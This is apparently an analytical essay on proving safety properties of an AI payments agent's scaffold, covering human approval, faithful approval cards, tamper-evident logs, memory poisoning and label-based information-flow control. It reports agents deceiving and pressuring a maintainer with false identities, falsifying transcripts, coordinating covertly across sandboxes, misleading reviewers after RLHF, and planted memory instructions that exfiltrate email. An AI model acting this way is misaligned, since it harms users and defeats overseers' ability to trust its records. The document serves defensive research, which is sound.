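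Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis and were free to ignore it. The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with a control group that received only error-free ones. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the control group scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. A newsletter is a weak source for these figures, but they agree with the other studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals also did worse with incorrect AI advice than with none.

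The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Rejecting a payment usually takes extra effort too, because approving takes one click while a proper rejection means finding the contract.

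### Training that rewards approval

In these experiments, the text did not come from a model trained to get errors past a reviewer. In 2024 there was evidence that ordinary training might teach a model to do this. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people, or a second model imitating them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

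Thirty-five evaluators judged answers to two-choice questions about long passages, with three minutes for each question, and ten computer science and engineering students judged solutions to programming problems, with ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted. For the questions, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but many wrong programs passed every test they wrote.

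Later work has cast serious doubt on the explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the passages, so the model could learn only to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran one setting with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards for less accurate answers. They also found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems. They did not repeat the human study, and they still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

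The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence about what normal training does. But the origin of a text makes no difference to K, because the arbitrary-output assumption also covers a badly trained model. The critique concerns how the model came to write convincing wrong answers, not how the evaluators responded to them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which nobody can read carefully in the three minutes the evaluators had. An operator with a folder of contracts and a queue of proposals is in a similar position, with the evidence at hand but not enough time to use it.

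### When people resist

Evidence also suggests that professionals do not simply adopt what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations and compares the notes of physicians who had PreA's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups of notes (*P* = 0.81), and history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ significantly.

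The trial took place in real consultations, so it is more realistic than most of the experiments above, and it is evidence against the idea that doctors copy whatever they see. But if PreA's assessments mostly agreed with what the physicians would have concluded on their own, the notes would look alike even if the physicians had relied on it. The result also concerns typical text from a cooperative system, whereas K has to hold for text chosen by a hostile one too.

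The study by Spitzer and colleagues also supports the optimistic side. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and they overrode about 70% of its wrong diagnoses. A stated reason gives the reader something to check, so deleting all of the payments agent's notes could do harm when the model is honest. A note such as "amount differs from the purchase order" helps the operator catch errors.

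The closest real case to an approval decision involved a proposed change to software. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

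The maintainer was in a similar position to the operator, having to decide alone whether to accept a proposed change that was supported by text from apparently independent people. The refusal shows that a person can withstand deliberate pressure from a capable model. As evidence for K, though, it is only one rejection of one proposal, and AISI itself attributes the good outcome in several cases to "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer could also inspect the code instead of relying on what its supporters wrote.

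The incident also makes the worst case less hypothetical, because it shows that a current model can identify a human approval as an obstacle and choose its text accordingly. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the exercise, and one possible solution needed a person's approval. However, AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed the situation was real. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

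### From voters and patients to payments

The political results do not translate into approval rates, so a 10-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that an operator will approve 10% more false invoices. An operator's job also differs from a survey in several ways, and only some of these differences make the operator harder to persuade.

The operator's main advantage is that a debt leaves records. An operator who doubts a note can look for the contract and the delivery slip, while a participant discussing immigration policy had no such records to check. This helps only if the operator checks them, and the labelling experiment suggests that people check less often when it takes effort. But a plausible note meets little resistance, because hardly any operator has a firm prior belief about invoice 41, whereas people may have held their political views for decades.

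Accountability probably helps. Survey participants lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas an operator may have to explain a loss to an auditor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect how much people over-rely on automated output. But the operator may also have to explain why a supplier stopped delivering, and a well-chosen note can appeal to that responsibility instead. Training helps as well, judging by the experienced radiologists, though even they gave incorrect ratings to most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Time pressure works against the operator, who may have less than the three minutes that Wen's evaluators had.

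Knowing that the text comes from a model may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. The effect of repeated exposure is harder to judge. An operator who reads the log every day may learn where the model tends to go wrong. But the proof allows for a model that is right for six months and then goes wrong, and ten correct ratings were enough to give Dratsch's fictitious product considerable influence. No experiment here followed the same professional through months of mostly correct text, as an operator would normally read. Many approval requests also cause fatigue, which is a separate problem.

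I expect a trained operator with easy access to the records to resist a false note better than a survey participant resists a political argument. But I expect an operator with a long queue and scattered records to do no better than the doctors.

 The difference between these two operators lies in the working conditions, which the company controls, and not in the verified program.

The note described earlier claims that a supplier confirmed the debt by phone and will stop deliveries tonight. No file mentions the call, so the operator cannot check it against the records. The deadline makes checking harder, because the person who could confirm the call may have gone home. If the log also holds months of accurate notes, the operator has reasonable grounds to trust this one. The note doesn't need brilliant rhetoric, and each of these elements matches a condition under which people in the experiments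 relied on wrong information.

Even a small effect can lead to a wrong payment, because P does not limit how many proposals the model makes. If an operator approves 1% of proposals for payments the company does not owe, and judges each one independently, the probability of at least one wrong payment in 100 such proposals is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator would grow suspicious after a run of bad proposals, but a model could spread them over a year among thousands of correct ones. The perfect record of 300 rejections does not rule out an error rate of nearly 1%.

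A company can run the experiment on its own staff by mixing false proposals into their normal work and blocking the resulting payments. Some of the false proposals should come with notes that another model has selected for persuasiveness, since selection made a considerable difference in the 2025 study, and others should have no note. A wrong approval refutes K in either case, but the remedy differs. If operators approve false proposals mainly after reading persuasive notes, shorter notes or a fixed template may help. If they approve just as many without a note, the text is not the cause, and the company needs to give them more time or better access to the contracts.

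## Does the reviewer see what the program will do?

More time and better access to the contracts help only if the operator looks up the right contract. The scaffold pays the payee and amount it has stored, but the operator knows only what appears on the screen. If the screen shows a different payee or amount, the operator can check every visible detail and still approve the wrong payment.

### Two payees, one display

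Suppose the approval screen cuts off payee names after twenty characters. The company owes 9,000 euros to Northern Building Supplies. The model proposes to pay 9,000 euros to Northern Building Surveys, which has done no work for the company. The screen shows both names as "Northern Building Su". The operator finds the contract and the delivery note from Supplies, sees that the amount matches, and approves. The program then pays Surveys. P holds because the stored payee is the same in `approved` and `paid`. The model can get this approval without writing a persuasive note.

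The operator sees *D*(*p*), where *p* is the stored proposal and *D* is the renderer, the code that turns it into characters on the screen. Their answer therefore has the form *g*(*t*, *D*(*p*)), but Assumption K writes it as *h*(*t*, *p*), as if they could see *p* itself. Let *p* be the payment to Surveys and *q* the one to Supplies. Since *D*(*p*) = *D*(*q*), an operator who has read the same notes gives the same answer to both. K then requires them to reject *q*, although the company owes it. This holds for every function *g*, so care and training make no difference. An operator with only this screen to go by must either refuse a genuine debt or risk paying a false one.

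Display fidelity is the property that rules this out. Two different actions must never produce the same display, and reading the display back must give the action. If *R* is the convention for reading a display, the property is

*R*(*D*(*p*)) = *p* for every proposal *p*.

The equation also covers the requirement that different actions look different. If *D*(*p*) = *D*(*q*), then *p* = *R*(*D*(*p*)) = *R*(*D*(*q*)) = *q*.

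*R* has to be the convention that operators actually use, fixed before anyone writes the renderer. In an exchange that Ken Kubota (2017) posted to a mailing list, Mark Adams, who wrote the theorem prover HOL Zero, pointed out that a system could print "true" as "false" and make the matching mistake when reading it back. Likewise, a payment screen could show every 90 as 9,000 and every 9,000 as 90. No two proposals would look the same, and an *R* that swapped the amounts back would recover each one, but the operator would be wrong about both amounts.

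To repair the payments screen, trusted code builds a card from the stored values and prints them in full:

```
Payee:  "Northern Building Surveys"
Amount: 9000.00 EUR
```

The model's explanation goes below the card, in a box labelled as the agent's words. The model also chooses the payee's name, and a name containing a line break could add a false "Amount" line. To prevent this, the renderer prints ordinary letters, digits, spaces and simple punctuation as they are, and replaces every other character, including the quotation mark and the backslash, with a backslash and a fixed-length code. Reading the card back means taking the text between the two quotation marks, turning each code into its character, and reading the number on the next line. Each of these steps undoes one step of the renderer, so *R*(*D*(*p*)) = *p*. Dafny or Lean can check this argument because it concerns only strings.

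A screen of fixed size can show only finitely many different images, so no card can be faithful for names of unlimited length. The scaffold can let the operator scroll, but then the card is faithful only if the operator scrolls to the end. It is simpler to discard any proposal whose name does not fit. This adds a row to the inductive proof of P in which both lists are unchanged.

The proof compares characters, but different characters can look the same to the operator. If the list of ordinary letters contains only Latin ones, a Cyrillic letter that looks Latin would appear as a code. But a capital I and a lower-case l are both Latin, and they look the same in many fonts. Two companies can also have exactly the same name. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found this weakness in the sample card of the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design for payments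 by agents. The card showed a name chosen by the merchant, while the signed permission was tied to an identifier, so two payees could look the same on the card. The payments agent should therefore include the account number in both the action and the card. A warning when the company has never paid that account before would also help, and Kodathala and colleagues' design includes one.

### Earlier cases of the same problem

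In work on digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign" is the requirement that the screen show exactly what the signature covers. Kodathala and colleagues note that this fails whenever someone who benefits from a mismatch controls the display. European rules for remote payments already require something similar. The code that authorizes a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

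Kodathala and colleagues apply this rule to agents. In their design, a gateway on a separate machine stores the agent's request and draws the card. The user's phone then signs a digest of the request, a short value computed from it that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the request does. The gateway carries out the stored version. Using Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, they proved that an approval covers one specific request and works only once. But the phone's authenticator does not display what it signs, so the claim that the user saw the request depends on an unproved assumption that the page shows the card faithfully.

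The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows what can happen when that hypothesis is false. Bybit's wallet required signatures from several people. Their interface showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave control of the wallet to thieves, who took about 1.5 billion dollars. The signatures were valid, much as P holds when the program pays Surveys. Having several signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same interface.

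Software reviewers can have the same trouble with plain text. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* (2021) that invisible characters that control text direction can make an editor display code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A reviewer may then approve a different program from the one that will run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for scaffolds, recommends showing such characters as codes, as on the payments card.

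Current tools differ in what they show the reviewer. Kodathala and colleagues found that OpenClaw, an agent program, already converts invisible characters on its approval card. They also tested the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, which has a feature that lets a tool's server ask the user a question. The software passed on whatever text the server wrote. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went ahead after the user's side accepted. The protocol's documentation directs sensitive questions to a different mode, so this result concerns a feature that developers should not use for payments.

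People also read the proof of P through a display. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Pollack observed that a person reads a theorem as a string of characters, whereas the proof checker works on an internal tree. A reader who does not understand how the two are related has no reason to believe anything the checker reports, however reliable its core is. Freek Wiedijk later called a failure of this kind "Pollack-inconsistency". According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, he argued that a system should be able to parse every formula it prints, and showed that the proof assistants of the time failed this test to some extent.

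*Stateless HOL* (2011) gives an example from a modified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. A user defines X as 0, removes the definition, and defines X as 1. The system keeps both theorems and prints them as "X = 0" and "X = 1". They look contradictory, but the two Xs are different constants internally, and the system correctly prevents anyone from deriving 0 = 1 from them. A few extra lines in the printing code could mark the old theorem as obsolete. *Stateless HOL* omits these lines and notes that the standard version of HOL Light already had such printing problems, which apparently nobody considered serious.

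That attitude is reasonable when a proof assistant's users want to know the truth, but less so when an arbitrary model chooses the names. Kubota argues that a printer and parser should ideally withstand a malicious user, but thinks this is probably achievable only in the less interactive systems. An approval card is about as simple as such a system could be, since it has only a few fields and the user cannot add notation.

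Researchers can verify printers, but they have to choose the right theorem. *A Pretty Expressive Printer* (2023) presents a printer with a Lean proof, to its authors' knowledge the first of its kind. The proof shows that the printer's layouts are valid and optimal, but not that a reader can recover the original from them. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) addresses that recovery. The goal is to print each term so that the proof assistant Isabelle can read it back, infer the types and recover the original term. The printed term should also have as few type annotations as possible, because they make formulas harder to read. Approval cards have the same conflict, since every account number and character code adds to what the operator must read.

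### What a faithful card adds

Kodathala and colleagues measured the benefit by showing the same requests in two forms, as a description written by the agent and as a card generated by trusted code. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. The agent's description omitted the copy. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all of them accepted the request when shown the description but rejected it when shown the card, which listed both recipients.

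Across all tests with these models, the card raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though mostly because of a flaw in the test material. In a separate test with a simulated approver that compares the card with the task, attacks using false descriptions succeeded 3% of the time, down from 54%.

No people took part in these experiments, and Kodathala and colleagues say they make no claim about how often people notice an attack. The results show that the agent's descriptions lacked information an attentive reader could use, but the experiments did not measure how attentive an operator would be after a morning of approvals. Showing the card on a second device had no measurable benefit over showing a trusted card on the agent's own machine, which suggests that the card's content mattered more than where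 it appeared.

Even a correct card doesn't help if the request can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues could test for this in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, someone with access to the paused run, its stored history or a later processing step could change what the program executed. The payments agent avoids this problem because it makes the payment using the values it stored before drawing the card.

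### Whether anyone looks

A faithful card does not help an operator who clicks "approve" without reading it. The share of requests that users accept is hard to interpret as a measure of attention. Suppose 990 of 1,000 proposals are correct. A perfect checker approves 99% of them, and an operator who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that the agent is good, that its users are careless, or both.

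Past approvals are not good evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A tool that learns from earlier answers which permission requests it can skip could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

Reports of failures are more direct evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports in both groups. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Many failures therefore occurred without anyone deciding whether to allow the harmful action. These numbers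 do not measure the share of all users who approve blindly, because people tend to write reports when something has gone wrong.

Many of the uninformative prompts were accurate. A prompt that shows `python3 setup.py` displays the whole command, and no other command looks the same, but the prompt does not show the code in the script that the command will run. Display fidelity is therefore most useful when the action is narrow. A payee, an account and an amount describe nearly everything a payment does, while the text of a shell command may reveal little about its effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but other users typically cannot.

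Designers can reduce the number of prompts, but each method has a drawback. According to the survey, an "always allow" button saves effort but widens what the agent may do without making this obvious. Some systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. For the payments agent, this would mean approving a list of invoices at once, and the operator would still have to check every line for K to hold.

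An arbitrary model can also deliberately worsen fatigue by sending many requests until the operator approves one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on requests within a run in any of the seven agent frameworks where they could test for one. Their own design has limits, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. That range depends on how they modelled the person, so it suggests the defence may be weak but doesn't estimate the success rate against real operators.

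The scaffold's author can at least prove a limit on the workload. If checking a proposal's contract takes five minutes, an operator can check 96 proposals in an eight-hour day. The scaffold can discard any proposals after the 96th, and a short induction like the one for P shows that it never displays more. This limit guarantees that the operator has time to check, though they may spend the time on something else. The limit also lets a malicious model use up the day's quota with worthless proposals, so that genuine invoices go unpaid. Such a delay is usually easier to fix than a wrong payment.

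Other useful rules also concern only the program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires the scaffold to show its own warning before the agent's words, never to answer an approval request automatically, and to withdraw all open requests when someone stops the run. It reports tests of these rules, not proofs, but each rule describes steps that a formal model of the scaffold could include.

### Records are displays too

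The approval card disappears after the click, so anyone who later asks what happened has to rely on the records, which can mislead in the same way as the card. Suppose the payments agent's scaffold writes its own entries and the model's notes to one file as plain text. A note reading "Operator approved 9,000 euros to Northern Building Surveys" may then look exactly like a genuine approval. If the scaffold instead labels each entry with its author and converts any character in the notes that could imitate a label, a reader can always tell the two apart. The proof is much the same as for the card.

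The log also needs integrity, meaning that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before. Changing an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, an attacker would have to recompute the rest of the chain, and the design by Kodathala and colleagues makes this impractical without a secret key. A proof about such a log assumes that the digests are secure and that the agent cannot reach the key or the logging code. Even then, it shows only that the entries are the ones the scaffold wrote, which may include false notes.

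A transcript from a current agent may not faithfully record what the agent did. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. This percentage comes from one unusual incident, in which agents were actively trying to alter their records, and it includes only the falsifications that the investigators found.

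The investigators also had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, more than they could read, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A tamper-proof log would have prevented only the falsification of transcripts. Someone would still have had to read them or trust another model's account of them.

A short summary cannot have display fidelity with respect to the whole record, because there are far more possible transcripts than one-page summaries, so many transcripts must share a summary. Trusted code can still compute some summaries exactly, such as the total paid to each account, and a proof can cover those. Nobody has comparable code for deciding whether an agent tried to mislead someone. If a language model answers that question, the reviewer is again reading arbitrary text.

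### Dividing the reader assumption

The renderer makes it possible to divide K into a statement about the program and a statement about the operator:

- **Display:** for every proposal *p*, *R*(*D*(*p*)) = *p*.
- **Judgement:** for every text *t* and every card *s*, if *g*(*t*, *s*) = approve, then the company owes the payment *R*(*s*).

The judgement and display statements together imply K. Suppose the operator approves *p* after reading *t*. The operator saw the card *D*(*p*), so by the judgement statement the company owes *R*(*D*(*p*)). By the display statement, *R*(*D*(*p*)) is *p*.

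An engineer can prove the display statement for the strings that the renderer produces. A related proof can show that the card stays the same whatever the model writes in its own box, and another can show that the log keeps its integrity if the digests are secure and the key is protected. These proofs remove the formatting code, which made the two building firms look the same, from the trusted base. The font, the browser and the physical screen remain in it.

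The judgement statement is still a claim about a person. It fails if the operator approves without looking, misreads a correct card, or is persuaded by an accurately displayed note. Pollack found a similar limit with theorems. A machine can check that a proof follows the rules, but readers have to judge informally, from their own understanding, whether the printed theorem means what someone claims. The company's tests with false proposals can support the judgement statement, and a faithful card makes the results easier to interpret because it rules out the renderer as the cause of a wrong approval.

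## What changes when another model reads the text later?

Tests with false proposals measure how a person responds to the model's text, but much of that text also reaches other models, often without anyone reading it first. For example, if the model notes on Monday that a certain firm's invoices need no checking, that note goes straight into Tuesday's prompt. An agent with a memory file might condense the note into a standing rule and delete the original. If the log containing the note is on a shared drive, the agent that prepares the monthly accounts reads it too. The operator may paste the note into an email, which a colleague's AI assistant then summarizes. If the company trains a model on its old logs, the note can affect that model even after someone has deleted the log.

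### A later run of the same agent

The note cannot break P, because the proof already allows for the worst possible model on Tuesday. This remains true even if the log contains a thousand such notes or the company switches models overnight.

If someone also proves a property P′ of the accounts agent's scaffold under the arbitrary-output assumption, then P and P′ both hold regardless of what the log contains, because neither proof depends on it. Engineers can therefore combine proofs about separate scaffolds without assuming anything about the text that passes between them.

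The note can change the number of false proposals that reach the operator. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 proposals a year, one in 500 is false, and the operator wrongly approves 1% of the false ones. That gives ten false proposals a year and, on average, one wrong payment every ten years. If planted notes raise the share of false proposals to one in ten, the operator will see 500 a year and wrongly approve about five. P holds in both cases. The company measured the rate of one in 500 with ordinary logs, so it has no reason to expect the same rate with logs that contain planted notes.

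### Instructions planted in memory

An outsider can plant such text if the agent reads outside documents and saves what it learns. Early experiments on this were somewhat artificial. MINJA, a 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries to the agent, reportedly planted its text over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that these figures come largely from idealized settings. Another early attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that simply removing duplicates would prevent this.

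Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested a more realistic attack, in which the attacker sends one email to the user of an email assistant. The assistant reads the email and stores a hidden instruction from it in memory. Many sessions later, when the user mentions their taxes or health, the assistant forwards that message to the attacker. An automated search wrote the attack emails, trying eight variants per round for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers measured success in a separate test environment. Without a memory defence, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% against GPT-5-mini, even with 100 harmless sessions in between.

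Those figures are the highest across four kinds of memory, and other models did much better. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same benchmark. With no defence, the highest success rate was 80% against Kimi-K2.5 and 20% against GPT-5.4, while no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. That last result covers only the attacks in the test.

Planting text in a model's memory is easier than getting it to change what the model does later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts. In its tests of the whole attack, when the user's later request was closely related to the planted text, the attack changed the models' answers in 41% to 74% of cases and their actions in 3% to 66%, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.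 According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), planted text also has less effect in a memory that already holds a long harmless history, because it competes with other entries for retrieval.

The scaffold always puts the end of the payments agent's log into the prompt, so a later model sees recent notes without having to retrieve them. A note drops out of the prompt after enough newer ones are added, unless a later model copies it. But the attack by Das and colleagues needs an assistant that can send email without approval. The payments agent can't do that, so a planted instruction can only lead it to read files, write notes and make proposals.

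Das and colleagues also tested four defences, which lowered the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. The strictest defence stopped every attack, but when Jiang and colleagues tested it on seven kinds of ordinary task, every model using it failed completely on at least one kind.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A company might add two model reviewers to catch bad proposals before they reach the operator. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of them. Let *A* be the event that one reviewer misses a bad proposal and *B* the event that the other does. Then

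Pr(*A* and *B*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* given *A*).

If the errors are independent, Pr(*B* given *A*) is 5%, and both reviewers miss 0.25% of bad proposals, or one in 400. If they miss exactly the same proposals, Pr(*B* given *A*) is 100%, and both miss 5%, or one in 20. The two individual miss rates are consistent with either result. To find out which is closer to the truth, the company can give one reviewer only the bad proposals that the other has missed.

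Even that measurement is an average over the company's test proposals, and an arbitrary model does not choose from the same set. If both reviewers would accept a particular false proposal with its accompanying text, the model can return it every time, and both reviewers will then miss every bad proposal. Their measured miss rates therefore put no upper limit on the damage from text chosen to mislead both.

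Jiang and colleagues face this problem in PerMIT, a memory system in which agents can use each other's entries once enough reviewers have confirmed them. If each honest reviewer has at least probability *q* of catching a poisoned entry, even when all earlier reviewers have accepted it, then *n* honest reviewers all accept it with probability at most (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The full bound on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through adds a term for a panel that settles disputes. For one set of assumed error rates, this bound is under 0.9% per attempt.

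In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated errors among reviewers raised the risk, and requiring more confirmations eventually stopped helping because the panel could still make mistakes. They therefore recommend reviewers from different models and users. In their live test, however, a single model family wrote, checked and reviewed the entries. None of the 12 poisoned entries they submitted got through, but by the formula used earlier for operators, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 22%. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the system against an attacker who searches for text that fools the live reviewers.

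### Agents that could exchange messages

Errors can also coincide because the models communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They used a service that supplied software packages to all the agents. METR believes the service was not designed to keep users apart.

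Many of the agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found the earlier messages and joined in. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and in a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received tasks that traced back to it. Testing one agent by itself would not have shown what the group could do. METR found that together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, partly because some were willing to risk failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest.

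The agents ran in separate sandboxes that shared a service. Two agents are isolated only if neither can change anything that the other can observe, and a shared service often breaks this condition without anyone noticing. For example, downloading a package is also a write if the request leaves a trace that other users can see. Mistaking such a write for a harmless read can also undermine effect exclusivity, because an engineer may leave it out of the list of external effects.

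The incident also points to a problem with estimating how often an agent misbehaves. A company that runs an agent 1,000 times to make this estimate usually treats the runs as independent samples. If the agents can exchange messages, a discovery in one run can change hundreds of others, and the 1,000 runs contain much less information than 1,000 independent runs would.

### Noninterference and labels

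In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a precise definition of isolation called noninterference, which means that changing untrusted inputs does not change trusted outputs. Testing it takes two runs with the same trusted inputs and different untrusted ones, and the trusted outputs must match. P is simpler because a single run is enough to show a violation.

The payments agent's proposals fail this test because a different invoice or note can lead to a different proposal. Designers therefore use information-flow control, in which each piece of data has a label showing its origin and each result inherits the labels of all its inputs. The program checks these labels before a sensitive action.

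Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built such labels into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. An LLMbda program can prompt a model, temporarily copy a conversation or clear it, and run code that the model writes. In the simplest version, a label is a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret. If an invoice has the label U, so does a payee name taken from it. The conversation has a label too. Once the invoice is in the prompt, every later answer in that conversation gets the label U, because nobody can tell which parts of the prompt influenced the answer. The function that sends money can then require a recipient without the label U, and the program stops if the check fails.

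Monday's note would therefore make all of Tuesday's conversation untrusted. To avoid this, a program can have the model read the note in a separate, cleared conversation and return a single fact from it. That fact is still labeled U, but the main conversation stays trusted as long as the fact does not enter it.

Garby and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by a model. Models sample their answers at random, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. The theorem therefore compares probability distributions over results instead of single results. Programs may also fail to finish, for instance because a label check stops them. The theorem is termination-insensitive, which means untrusted data can still affect whether a program finishes.

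The theorem covers the trusted parts of the results from two starting points that differ only in untrusted data. Under the theorem, there is a single distribution that gives each result at least as much probability as either starting point does. If both programs always finish, the probabilities from each starting point add up to 1, so the two starting points must give identical distributions. Otherwise the statistical distance between those distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 2% of runs fail to finish from one starting point and 4% from the other, the distance is at most 3%.

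Like the proof of P, the theorem does not require the model to behave well, but it does assume that each answer depends only on the conversation so far and on chance. A model provider that secretly kept a memory of earlier conversations would violate this assumption.

The interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model is itself written in Lean, and the theorems apply to that program. Garby and colleagues believe it is the first agent harness for which this is true. By contrast, Moon and Varshney's proof is about a formal model of PocketFlow, which runs in Python. Garby and colleagues' proofs do not cover the network call to the language model, which they treat as an unknown function.

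### Endorsement and the two successful attacks

Strict labels would stop the payments agent completely, because every payee comes from an invoice. LLMbda therefore has an explicit endorsement instruction, which removes U from a value. The safest uses are narrow. For example, if a model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the program endorses only the category, the sender controls at most three bits of trusted data. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsement cannot expose secrets, since removing U leaves S in place. An attacker cannot simply insert an endorsement into code generated from untrusted text, because the code and everything it produces have the label U unless an earlier endorsement has already removed it.

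An agent written in LLMbda was attacked in 1,296 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks (16 tasks, nine attacks, three models and three repetitions), and the attack succeeded in two of them. Labels were not responsible for all of this result, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan would never have used the tool the attacker needed.

Both successes came from one combination, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The agent had to endorse the contents to do what the user asked. Both occurred with GPT-5.2, against which the attack succeeded in two of three runs. An attacker who knew about this weakness would therefore succeed much more often than two times in 1,296. Narisetty and colleagues warn that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, so good results on it may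 not hold against an attacker who adapts.

Without endorsement, the attack failed, but some legitimate tasks failed too. When there were no attacks, one model completed 30 of 48 tasks, down from 36, and another completed 26, down from 31. The payments agent faces the same choice with every invoice, since a label shows only that the invoice came from outside, not whether the company owes the money.

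### Where the tracking ends

A theorem about labels holds only where the program tracks them. CaMeL, the label-based defence described earlier, has an interpreter that tracks labels while it runs a plan. If the plan fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter gets a new plan and retries. Garby and colleagues point out that this loop can leak secrets.

Suppose the interpreter blocks a plan only if an account balance is above a certain amount. Whether the plan ran or failed then reveals one bit about the balance. The guarantees of most label systems, including LLMbda, allow this leak in a single run. But the Python loop receives the bit without a label and can try again with a different amount. Each attempt can halve the range of possible balances, so 20 attempts are enough to find any balance below about a million euros to the nearest euro.

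CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this weakness. The LLMbda agent instead makes the retry loop part of the labelled program. Errors from real data would soon make every later attempt untrusted, so the agent tests its plan on invented data until it works, then runs a final version once on the real account.

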